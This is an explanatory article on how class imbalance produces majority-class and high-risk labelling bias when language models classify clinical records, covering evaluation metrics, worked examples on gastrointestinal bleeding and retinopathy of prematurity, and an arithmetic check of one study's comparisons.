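# Bias toward the majority class and the high-risk class when language models classify imbalanced clinical data

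## Clinical classification with language models and the problem of rare classes

Clinical classification means sorting patient records into a fixed set of classes, such as low and high risk of death, or sepsis and no sepsis. Hospitals have long used scoring rules and statistical models for this work, and researchers now also try large language models. These are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then trained further to follow instructions. In most clinical datasets, one class is far more common than the others, which is called class imbalance. On such data, a model can assign the most common class more often than it truly occurs, which is majority-class bias, or assign the severe class more often than it truly occurs, which is high-risk bias. A model with either bias can still score very well on a single metric.

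Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a hospital and that 50 of them are truly high risk. Model A labels all 1,000 low risk. Model B labels 700 of them high risk, including 48 of the 50 who really are. A confusion matrix, a table that counts cases by their true class and the class the model assigned, lays out the results:

| | Truly high risk (50) | Truly low risk (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A labels high risk | 0 | 0 |
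| Model A labels low risk | 50 | 950 |
| Model B labels high risk | 48 | 652 |
| Model B labels low risk | 2 | 298 |

The usual measures all come from these counts. Prevalence is the share of patients who truly belong to the class of interest, here 5%. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, which is 95% for model A and 34.6% for model B. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of truly high-risk patients whom the model labels high risk, which is 0% for A and 96% for B. Specificity is the share of truly low-risk patients whom the model labels low risk, which is 100% for A and 31.4% for B. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. It is 6.9% for B (48 of 700) and undefined for A, which labels no patients high risk.

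A hospital that considered only accuracy would choose model A, even though it detects no cases. If it considered only sensitivity, it would choose model B and have to follow up 652 people unnecessarily. Both measures also depend on the reference label, which is the label evaluators treat as true. It comes from a chart review, a later outcome or a billing code, any of which can be wrong.

### Skewed labels and unequal harms

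Much of the imbalance in clinical data arises because some outcomes and diseases are rare. In emergency and intensive care, critical outcomes such as death in hospital, cardiac arrest and septic shock account for far fewer records than ordinary ones (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025, *Robustness and Scalability Of Machine Learning for Imbalanced Clinical Data*). Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested language models on datasets in which 191 of 1,205 sepsis patients (16%) died within 30 days and 72 of 584 patients with acute leukaemia (12%) had the promyelocytic subtype.

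Some of the skew, though, comes from how researchers assemble the data. The leukaemia figure would have been about 8% if Bigan and Dufour had not dropped a third subtype to get a two-way task. The outcome of interest can also be the more common one. In Bigan and Dufour's third dataset, 258 of 462 patients with gastric cancer had lymph node metastasis. *REACT-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of seven prediction tasks in intensive care, has positive shares ranging from 13.6% for readmission within 30 days to 69.5%. The high-risk class is usually the minority class in clinical data, but evaluators need to check that it is.

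Severity scales are skewed differently, with cases clustered in the middle. The Emergency Severity Index, which most US emergency departments use, runs from level I (most urgent) to level V. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses assigned 61.4% of the visits to level III, 0.6% to level I and 0.8% to level V.

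Undertriage, the failure to recognise a severely ill patient, contributes to delayed care, illness and death, while overtriage may tie up beds, tests and staff. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025) observe that in machine learning generally, satisfactory overall performance can hide failure on small groups, which are often the ones that matter most.

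Human triage already leans toward caution. By Sax and colleagues' definitions, nurses overtriaged 28.9% of visits and undertriaged 3.3%. These definitions rely on hindsight, and the one for overtriage is broad. It includes any level II or III patient who went on to use fewer than two types of resource, such as laboratory tests or imaging. By the study's narrower definitions, overtriage was still clearly more common than undertriage, at about 7% compared with about 1%. Yet triage identified only 66% of critically ill patients.

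A surplus of high-risk labels is not in itself a defect. A clinic may reasonably accept many false alarms when a missed case could be fatal and the follow-up is a cheap blood test, but fewer when the follow-up is an intensive-care bed. A model's bias is a problem because nobody at the clinic chose it, and nobody knows how large it is unless someone measures it.

### How a language model is made to classify

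There are four common routes from a patient record to a label, and researchers often combine them. Sakai and Lam (2026), in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, reviewed 65 studies published between 2020 and the third quarter of 2024. Fine-tuning was the main approach in 35 of them and prompt engineering in 17. (Their count includes BERT and its relatives, smaller models that researchers normally fine-tune, so it probably understates how common prompting is among users of today's chat models.)

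The simplest approach is zero-shot classification, in which the model receives an instruction and a record but no labelled examples. In *Affective-ROPTester*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels in infants born too early, from hospital admission notes in Chinese. Their instruction tells the model to act as a specialist in premature infants' eyes, names three categories (low, medium and high risk) and forbids it to write anything else. Without examples, the model can rely only on its training and the one note it is given.

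A second approach, in-context learning, places labelled examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt before the new case and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Bigan and Dufour print one of their sepsis prompts in full. It lists ten patients, each with age, blood values, other measurements and the outcome, and then an eleventh patient with no outcome given. Nine of the ten survive and one dies, because Bigan and Dufour sampled patients to match the class proportions of the whole dataset. Zhao and colleagues instead used a search algorithm to select the five training notes whose wording most resembled the new one, so the class mix in the prompt varied from infant to infant.

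Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on labelled records. This can improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model and raised its accuracy to 44.1%, from 34.7% with the plain instruction. But fine-tuning can also fail badly. In *LLM is Not All You Need* (2026), a fine-tuned Gemma model was only 1.5% accurate on a mental-health task with 12 classes, where picking classes at random would be about 8% accurate. The fine-tuned model did better on a two-class diabetes task, with 66.6% accuracy compared with 42.2% for a zero-shot Gemini model. Conventional models were far more accurate than either language model on both tasks.

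The remaining route asks for a probability in place of a bare label, and there are two ways to get one. The first reads it from the output tokens. A language model assigns every possible next token a score, or logit, and the evaluator can compare the scores of the tokens that stand for the classes. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked whether a patient had a given diagnosis, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and normalised the two logits with the softmax function:

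P(yes) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

where z_A and z_B are the logits of the two answers. When a label spans several tokens, as "survives" may, Bigan and Dufour add up the log probabilities of its tokens and exponentiate the sum. The second way is to ask for a number in words. Gao and colleagues put the question "How likely is it for the patient to have" the diagnosis, and took the percentage in the reply. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) has a variant in which the model lists its best few guesses among the diagnoses on offer, with a percentage for each.

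A language model's raw probabilities can't be read directly as clinical risks. Gao and colleagues tested two models that are now old, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, on data from 660 hospital patients. The token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whether the condition affected 43% of the patients or 11%, so a cut-off of 0.5 would label every patient "no". Bigan and Dufour, who used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with demonstrations in the prompt, instead found raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. The two studies used different models, prompts and patients, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference, but in both the labels depend heavily on the method used to turn probabilities into decisions.

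### What reaches the model and what changes only the score

Papers on this subject often report that a language model "struggles with imbalanced data". This phrase conflates how the model answers with how the score is calculated.

*Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) treats a model with frozen weights as a fixed family of functions, from which the prompt selects one. That function maps a patient's data to a probability. When a zero-shot model reads one record at a time, the labels of the other patients in the test set are not among its inputs. Adding 10,000 low-risk patients to the test set would not change its answer for a given patient, apart from the randomness of text generation. Class imbalance in the test set therefore cannot push such a model toward or away from the majority class. Any preference for a class comes from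 the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

Gao, Myers and colleagues note that a conventional classifier learns class prevalence from a table of past patients. A language model, by contrast, may have general knowledge of how common a disease is from encyclopaedias and similar text, but it is uncertain whether the model can apply that knowledge to a particular patient. It has no information about the particular hospital's caseload unless someone supplies it.

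In a small study of heart disease, language models overpredicted disease even though the test set was balanced. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) tested zero-shot GPT and Gemini models on 30 patients. Both had a recall of 93.3%, with precision of 60.9% for GPT and 56% for Gemini. These scores are possible only if 15 patients had the disease and 15 did not, and if GPT labelled 23 patients as diseased and Gemini 25. The sample is too small to estimate how much the models would overpredict disease in other patients.

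Class imbalance in the test set always affects a model's scores. Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest case, since they ran Qwen-2.5 with the same instruction on two versions of their data. On a nearly balanced test set of 331 notes, its accuracy was 39.3%. It labelled 92.6% of the high-risk infants correctly but only 5.4% of the low-risk ones. The full collection had 2,813 low-risk, 848 medium-risk and 331 high-risk notes (these add up to 3,992, although the paper gives the total as 3,922), and accuracy on it fell to 19.0%.

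Accuracy fell because the mix of classes changed, not because the model became worse at the task. Its average recall over the three classes was 39.9% on the balanced notes and 42.4% on the full set, so it treated each class much as before. Applying the recall for each class from the balanced test to the class counts of the full set gives an expected accuracy of about 16%, close to what Zhao and colleagues observed. They explain the result the same way: the model leans toward medium and high risk, and the full set has many more low-risk infants for it to misclassify. The same change would have raised the accuracy of a model that leaned toward low risk. The next section gives the formulas for such shifts.

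Label skew can still influence a model's answers, but only if it gets into the model or its prompt. If nine of the ten examples in a prompt are survivors, they give the model information about how common death is, whether or not the evaluator intended it. Kobayashi and colleagues expect examples drawn from the target population to serve as evidence about its outcomes, and they found that such examples can make a model's risk estimates more accurate, though they sometimes made the model overconfident. Skew can also enter through training, either when a model is fine-tuned on skewed records or when its earlier training included the dataset later used to test it. Bigan and Dufour guarded against the second problem by choosing datasets published after their models' training data ended. A user can also state the prevalence in the prompt.

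To save money, users often put many cases into one prompt and ask for all the labels together, but a case's label can then depend on the other cases in the batch. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested this on tasks outside medicine. They gave models 2,000 items in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. Reshuffling changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6–15% for four models with 14 to 32 billion. On star ratings, an easier task, the five smaller models changed under 4% of decisions. Both the neighbouring texts and the model's own earlier labels in the batch contributed to the effect. The overall ranking of the items against human labels barely changed, so an evaluator who checked only that ranking would have missed the effect. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving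 each ambiguous item its own prompt.

The experiment shows that the other cases in a batch can change a case's label, but because the batches were random, it does not show whether a run of low-risk patients would make the model more likely to label the next patient low risk. Something similar can happen when a model assesses a single patient repeatedly. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) followed 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed invasive ventilation. When the prompt included the model's previous assessment, its risk estimates averaged 9.5 percentage points higher than when it saw only the same patient's current state. The added context increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%.

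## How the label distribution changes accuracy, precision and other scores

In a two-class task, the prevalence p, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp are enough to predict a shift in accuracy like the one Zhao and colleagues saw in their retinopathy tests.

### The basic formulas

Among N patients, N·p are truly high risk. The model labels a share Se of them correctly, which gives N·p·Se correct high-risk labels. The other N·(1−p) patients are low risk, and the model wrongly labels a share 1−Sp of them high risk, which gives N·(1−p)·(1−Sp) false alarms. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive all four cells of the confusion matrix in this way. Three scores follow directly:

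accuracy = p·Se + (1−p)·Sp

share labelled high risk = p·Se + (1−p)·(1−Sp)

precision = p·Se / [p·Se + (1−p)·(1−Sp)]

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the size of each class, so it is close to specificity when high-risk patients are rare. As the share of high-risk patients in the test set grows, accuracy rises if the model's sensitivity is higher than its specificity and falls if sensitivity is lower.

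Precision reacts more strongly, which is easiest to see in odds:

precision / (1−precision) = [p / (1−p)] × [Se / (1−Sp)]

The odds that a patient flagged as high risk is truly high risk equal the odds among all patients multiplied by the model's sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the multiplier is 4.5. If half the patients are high risk, odds of 1:1 become 4.5:1, and precision is 82%. If 1% are high risk, odds of 1:99 become 4.5:99, and precision is 4%.

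The majority-class baseline is the larger of p and 1−p. When high-risk patients are the minority, a model's accuracy exceeds this baseline only if p·Se is larger than (1−p)·(1−Sp), which means that correct high-risk labels outnumber false alarms and precision is above 50%. Many useful screening tests have lower precision. Chicco and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for a disease that affects 101 of 100,001 people. It detects 100 of the 101 and raises 5,000 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95%, while calling everyone healthy would be 99.9% accurate. Yet a positive result makes disease about 19 times as likely as before, and only one of the 94,901 people with a negative result is ill.

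The direction of a model's class bias also depends on the prevalence of high-risk cases in the population. The share of cases labelled high risk matches the true prevalence only when false alarms and missed cases are equal in number, which happens at a prevalence of (1−Sp) / [(1−Sp) + (1−Se)]. The model overpredicts high risk below that prevalence and underpredicts it above. A model with fixed sensitivity and specificity can therefore be biased toward the high-risk class in a general clinic and toward the majority class in a sicker population.

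### Scores that combine both kinds of error

Researchers often replace accuracy with a score meant to cope better with skewed classes. Four are common for two-class labels. Writing q for the share labelled high risk, they are:

balanced accuracy = (Se + Sp) / 2

F1 = 2·p·Se / (p + q)

Matthews correlation = (Se + Sp − 1) × √[p·(1−p) / (q·(1−q))]

kappa = 2·p·(1−p)·(Se + Sp − 1) / [p·(1−q) + q·(1−p)]

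F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between true and assigned labels when both are coded 0 and 1. Cohen's kappa measures how much the true and assigned labels agree beyond the agreement expected from two unrelated sets of labels with the same class proportions. Only the formula for balanced accuracy does not include p. The table applies the formulas to one model, with sensitivity held at 90% and specificity at 80%.

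| Prevalence | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share labelled high risk | 55% | 34% | 24% | 21% |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Majority-class baseline | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

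The difference between an F1 of 0.86 and one of 0.08 here comes entirely from the patients, but a reader who saw the two scores in separate papers would conclude that the second model was far worse. Chicco and colleagues similarly advise against comparing values of MCC, the score they favour, from different sources. In their example, one publication reports a classifier with 70% sensitivity and specificity on balanced data, and another reports one with 80% for both on data with 5% positives. The first classifier has an MCC of 0.4 and the second 0.3, although the second is better on either dataset.

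F1 also ignores correctly labelled low-risk patients. A model that calls everyone high risk has an F1 of 2p / (1+p), which is 0.10 at a prevalence of 5%, 0.67 at 50% and nearly 1 at 99%. A fitted model can score little better than this. In *Evaluating the three-level approach of the U-smile method for imbalanced binary classification*, Więckowska, Kubiak and Guzik (2025) fitted logistic regression, a standard statistical model for two-way outcomes, to heart-disease data resampled to contain between 1% and 99% diseased patients. On test data its F1 was 0.003 at 1% disease, 0.682 at 50% and 0.994 at 99%. Calling everyone diseased would have scored 0.667 at 50% and 0.995 at 99%. MCC is undefined when a model gives every patient the same label, and at 1% disease Więckowska and colleagues could not calculate it for 912 of their 1,000 test samples.

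Balanced accuracy does not change with prevalence, and any random labelling scores 0.5 on it. However, it does not measure precision, so Chicco and colleagues' disease test has a balanced accuracy of 0.97 although only 2% of its positive results are correct. The stability of balanced accuracy also depends on having enough patients in the smaller class. In another of their examples, a classifier reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.9 on 100,010 cases, but half of that score depends on the only ten negative cases.

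### Scores for rankings

If a model gives each patient a graded score, such as a probability, evaluators can measure how well it ranks patients without choosing a cut-off. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1−Sp) at every cut-off. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen high-risk patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-risk one. Since each comparison takes one patient from each class, adding more low-risk patients of the same kind does not change AUROC.

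The main alternative is AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. Average precision is a common estimate of it. A random ranking has a precision of about p, the proportion of high-risk patients, at every cut-off, so its AUPRC is also about p. An AUPRC of 0.3 is therefore no better than a random ranking if 30% of patients are high risk, but much better than one if 1% are.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC and AUPRC for ten clinical datasets. Three of the models, all for diabetes, have AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.84. Their AUPRC is 0.13 on the dataset with 4% cases, 0.42 on the one with 13.9% and 0.74 on the one with 34.9%. The models and patients differ, so prevalence may not explain all of the gap, but AUPRC rises with prevalence, as the formulas predict.

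Their sepsis model has an AUPRC of 0.97 but an AUROC of only 0.70. This combination is possible only if survival was the positive class. Because 92.6% of the patients survived, a random ranking would then have an AUPRC of about 0.93. Swapping the two classes doesn't change AUROC but can change AUPRC greatly, so a paper that reports AUPRC needs to name the positive class.

Many evaluations of language models collect only a label for each patient, which gives a single operating point on the ROC plot instead of a curve. If an evaluator joins that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines, the area under them is (Se + Sp) / 2, which is balanced accuracy.

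### The dispute over which score to prefer

Advice to abandon AUROC on skewed data is widespread and still appears in recent papers. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, because many false alarms can still be a small share of a very large negative class, and finds the precision-recall curve often more informative. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for the same reason but also rejects AUPRC. It aims to find as many cases as possible while capping the proportion of false detections, whereas it describes AUPRC as keeping false detections low at a required sensitivity.

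The arithmetic behind the complaint is sound, as the disease test with 5,000 false alarms shows, but it may not count against AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures and finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC measures ranking and should not be expected to measure the harm done by false alarms. They also object to using class imbalance as a stand-in for how much worse one kind of error is than the other, because prevalence describes the population, while the harm from an error depends on the decision, such as whether to operate. AUPRC does not directly count low-risk patients who are correctly labelled, which is a drawback in medicine, where sparing a healthy person an operation matters.

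McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two measures differ. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen high-risk patient, FPR(t) the share of low-risk patients who score above t, and P(t) the share of all patients who do. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1−p) × average of [FPR(t) / P(t)]

Both averages are over the high-risk patients. Dividing by P(t) gives extra weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where few patients score higher.

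Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who are truly high risk come second and sixth. The AUROC is 0.69 and the average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, is 0.42. Moving the second-ranked patient up one place, past a low-risk patient, raises AUROC to 0.75 and average precision to 0.67. Moving the sixth-ranked patient up one place instead raises AUROC by the same amount, but average precision only reaches 0.45. In a screening programme, the sixth-ranked patient is more likely to be missed, so the less useful change raises average precision more. If a hospital has only one intensive-care bed to offer, the larger increase is appropriate because the top of the list matters most.

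McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC for general comparisons and for tasks where missed cases have serious consequences. They reserve AUPRC for settings where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. The fairness condition follows from the same weighting. Patients from a group with more disease tend to fill the top of the ranking, so selecting models by AUPRC can favour that group. It clearly did in simulations with groups at 5% and 1% prevalence. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and the effect grew as the difference in prevalence increased. The proof also assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for the low-prevalence group, which few models are.

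They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

A third group prefers MCC. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, want it to become the standard for two-class tasks because it is high only if sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of low-risk labels that are correct) are all high. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, replies that MCC is too conservative, and gives an example in which three errors in ten cases reduce it to 0.36 despite an accuracy of 70%. That low score seems fair, because four of the ten cases are positive and calling all ten negative would be 60% accurate. Li's stronger objection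 is that a measure of a model should not change whenever prevalence changes. Chicco and colleagues concede this point when they warn against comparing MCC across datasets.

Van Calster and colleagues reject most label-based scores because they are generally not proper. A measure is proper if, on average, nothing scores better than the true probabilities. Accuracy is proper only at a cut-off of 0.5, and balanced accuracy and F1 only at a cut-off equal to the prevalence, which clinicians seldom have reason to use. When the researchers recalibrated a model for ovarian cancer, its probabilities became more accurate, but most of its summary scores for labels got worse. They also tested whether each measure either describes statistical performance or properly weighs the consequences of errors. F1 was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both tests.

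For decisions, they recommend net benefit:

net benefit = p·Se − (1−p)·(1−Sp) × t / (1−t)

Here t is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. If t is 10%, the clinician accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so each false alarm subtracts one ninth of what a detected case adds. A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of both treating everyone and treating no one. Net benefit also depends on prevalence, as it should, because a test's value to a clinic depends on how common the condition is among its patients.

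Much of the dispute over which score to use goes away once the purpose is clear. Sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy and AUROC suit comparisons between datasets with different prevalence. A clinic that wants to know how many false alarms to expect needs precision at its own prevalence, which it can calculate from sensitivity, specificity and that prevalence. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports both AUROC and average precision because a model can rank patients well overall and still have low precision among those it ranks highest.

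### When sensitivity and specificity change too

The recalculations so far assume that only the proportions of the two classes change, but the patients within each class usually differ between real populations too. For example, a model might detect 95% of severe high-risk cases and 50% of mild ones. Its sensitivity would be 86% in an intensive-care unit where 80% of the high-risk patients are severe, but 59% in a clinic where 20% are. Specificity can also change, because a low-risk patient in intensive care usually looks sicker than one in a general practice.

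The way researchers collect a dataset can have the same effect. Chicco and colleagues point out that many medical test sets combine the patients a hospital happens to treat with a control group of arbitrary size, so the prevalence means little. If the controls are also unusually healthy, the measured specificity will be higher than it would be in ordinary use, and correcting for that requires data on the missing patients. Van Calster and colleagues add that measurement procedures and treatments differ between places and over time, and they advise against directly comparing models tested on different populations.

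Scores also change when a model is retrained on data with a different label distribution. Li took records of 6,214 people arrested in Florida and varied the share of reoffenders from 8% to 83% while keeping the total constant. He refitted five conventional models at each step and labelled cases with a cut-off of 0.5. At the lowest prevalence, sensitivity fell almost to zero and specificity rose almost to one. Balanced accuracy fell at both extremes, even though its formula does not include prevalence. AUROC barely changed, so the models still ranked people about as well and only the labels they assigned had shifted. Więckowska and colleagues also refitted their model at every level. Both studies therefore mix the effect of skewed training data with that of skewed test data, and only the effect of skewed test data applies to a language model whose weights and prompt stay the same.

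### A worked example: upper gastrointestinal bleeding

Bleeding from the oesophagus, stomach or upper intestine is a common emergency, and doctors must decide quickly who needs an urgent endoscopy. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Clinical Management of Patients*, Rajabnia, Davoodi and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, since overtaken by newer ones, on the records of 384 patients with this bleeding from two Iranian hospitals. The models classified each patient as high or low risk zero-shot, using symptoms, medical history, vital signs and blood tests. About 106 patients were high risk and 278 low risk, a prevalence of 27.6%.

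GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 0.66, and Gemini-2.5-Flash the lowest, at 0.40. The table's sensitivity, specificity, reported accuracy and balanced accuracy are the published figures. The other two columns are recalculated with the formulas above, and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported accuracy | Labelled high risk | Accuracy at 5% prevalence | Balanced accuracy |
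|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 20% | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 28% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 41% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Grok | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 58% | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 82% | 0.24 | 0.55 |

GPT-5 labelled roughly 78 patients high risk, 28 of them correctly. Gemini labelled about 314 high risk, including 94 of the 106 true cases. The less often a model used the high-risk label, the more accurate it was. Labelling all 384 patients low risk would have been 72.4% accurate, which is better than any of the five models and above the upper end of GPT-5's 95% confidence interval (0.61–0.71).

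Ranking the models by F1 nearly reverses the order, with Grok at 0.47, Gemini at 0.46 and GPT-5 last at 0.31. This ranking is no more informative, because calling everyone high risk would score 0.43, more than GPT-5, Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1.

Balanced accuracy ranges from 0.54 to 0.59, which suggests that the five models differ much less in skill than in how often they label a patient high risk. With only 106 high-risk patients, each value is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, so the study cannot rank the models with confidence, and some may be no better than chance. Llama 4 shows that a model can have almost no class bias and still classify poorly. It labelled 28% of patients high risk, almost exactly the true share, but most of those patients were not high risk, and it found only about 37 of the 106 who were.

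If sensitivity and specificity stayed fixed, the accuracy ranking of GPT-5 and Gemini would depend on the share of patients who were high risk. At 5% prevalence, GPT-5 would be 79% accurate and Gemini 24%. They would be equally accurate at a prevalence of about 49%. Gemini would lead by 55% to 54% at 50% prevalence, where accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and by 62% to 48% at 60%. The direction of GPT-5's bias would also depend on prevalence. In the study, it used the high-risk label too rarely, for 20% of patients when 28% were high risk. At 5% prevalence, it would use the label for 18% of patients, more than three times the actual share. These are projections, and the study's patients had all undergone endoscopy, so sensitivity and specificity might well differ in a wider group of people with suspected bleeding.

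The models look worse by net benefit than by either ranking. Suppose a hospital accepts nine unnecessary urgent endoscopies for each high-risk patient it finds. Treating everyone as high risk, which requires no model, then has a net benefit of 0.20. None of the five models exceeds this, with Gemini at 0.18 and GPT-5 at 0.06.

Rajabnia and colleagues defined high risk as unstable circulation (systolic blood pressure below 90, heart rate above 100, fainting or shock), continuing bleeding or suspected bleeding from varices, requiring urgent endoscopic treatment. The main article does not state whether the prompts included this definition, and leaves their full wording to a supplement. Most of these signs were in the records the models received, so a model given the definition could have applied much of it mechanically. If the prompts did not include it, each model had to use its own interpretation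 of "high risk", and part of the spread from 20% to 82% may reflect that. There is also reason to doubt the reference labels. The reviewing doctors found that GPT-5 tended to overclassify bleeding patients with a fast heart rate as urgent, but a heart rate above 100 is itself a sign of high risk under the stated definition.

### The comparison with clinical scores fails an arithmetic check

Rajabnia and colleagues conclude that the language models performed worse than the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a bedside score based on blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, symptoms and medical history. The published numbers are inconsistent with their statement that every method was tested on the same patients with the same class distribution.

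At a threshold of 1 point, the article reports a sensitivity of 0.96087, a specificity of 0.117647 and an accuracy of 0.624021 for the score. These values match correct labels for 221 of 230 high-risk patients and 18 of 153 low-risk patients, or 239 of 383 overall. The sensitivity cannot come from 106 high-risk patients, because 101 correct labels would give 0.953 and 102 would give 0.962. With 106 high-risk and 278 low-risk patients, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 0.35.

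The clinical score was tested on a set with 60% high-risk patients and the language models on one with 28%. If both sets came from the same 384 people, about 124 of them must have been high risk in one analysis and low risk in the other. The article does not explain the difference, which rules out comparing the two methods on accuracy, precision or F1. The clinical score's best F1 is 0.77, compared with 0.47 for Grok, but calling every patient high risk would score 0.75 at 60% prevalence. Balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence, and the clinical score still leads on it, with 0.68 at its best threshold. That lead is hard to interpret, though, because the two methods had to predict different labels.

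The same fault affects the hybrid models, which combine a clinical score with a language model's label. The figures for the Glasgow-Blatchford score plus Grok are consistent with 229 high-risk and 153 low-risk patients. Rajabnia and colleagues report that hybrids outperformed the language models alone. Adding the score raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.31 to 0.74, but calling every patient in the hybrids' test set high risk would give a slightly higher F1.

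The hybrids' AUROC values are also not comparable with the clinical score's, because each is the average of the hybrid's sensitivity and specificity, which is balanced accuracy. The article compares the best hybrid's 0.67 with the clinical score's true AUROC of 0.73, calculated over all thresholds. On balanced accuracy, the best hybrid has 0.67 and the clinical score 0.68.

The results for conventional machine-learning models do not fit the task either. They include a dummy classifier, which by default gives every case the most common label, with an accuracy of 0.24. In a two-class task it should score at least 0.5, and about 0.72 with a 72:28 split. Two of the other models have an accuracy of 0.12, so in a two-class task reversing all their answers would raise their accuracy to 0.88. Values this low would make sense if the task had several classes, perhaps the endoscopic findings that the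 study also asked the language models to predict. The article's observation that the language models scored higher than the conventional ones would then compare results on a two-class task with results on a much harder one.

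## Overprediction of high risk when the model is given no examples

Several language models overuse the high-risk label when they are given only an instruction. In the study by Rajabnia and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled 82% of the bleeding patients high risk, but GPT-5 favoured low risk on the same patients. Zhao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They ran the same retinopathy task with several instructions and two class distributions.

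### Retinopathy of prematurity on a balanced test set

Zhao and colleagues labelled the admission notes of preterm infants from a hospital in Guangdong by each infant's final diagnosis. Infants without retinopathy were labelled low risk, those with mild disease medium risk and those with severe disease high risk. Only 331 of the roughly 3,900 records were high risk, so they kept 331 from each class, 993 in total. A third of these formed the test set, with 112 low-risk, 111 medium-risk and 108 high-risk infants.

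The table shows how two models labelled them under the plain instruction. The counts are recalculated from the published percentages and average scores.

| True class | Model | Labelled low | Labelled medium | Labelled high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (112) | Qwen-2.5 | 6 | 79 | 27 |
| Low (112) | GPT-4o | 0 | 62 | 50 |
| Medium (111) | Qwen-2.5 | 0 | 24 | 87 |
| Medium (111) | GPT-4o | 0 | 8 | 103 |
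| High (108) | Qwen-2.5 | 0 | 8 | 100 |
| High (108) | GPT-4o | 0 | 2 | 106 |

GPT-4o overpredicted high risk even more than Qwen-2.5. It never used the low-risk label, and it labeled 92.79% of the medium-risk infants high risk. About 33% of all infants were high risk, but Qwen-2.5 labeled 65% of all infants high risk and GPT-4o labeled 78%. The three classes were almost equally common, so class imbalance in the test set cannot have caused the overprediction.

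Other models overpredicted high risk even more. GPT-4's average scores are consistent with labelling 301 of the 331 infants high risk, and those of Medllama, a small medical model, are consistent with labelling 328. Across the 21 models that Zhao and colleagues tested with this instruction, accuracy ranged from 31.7% to 47.7%, compared with about 33% for random labels.

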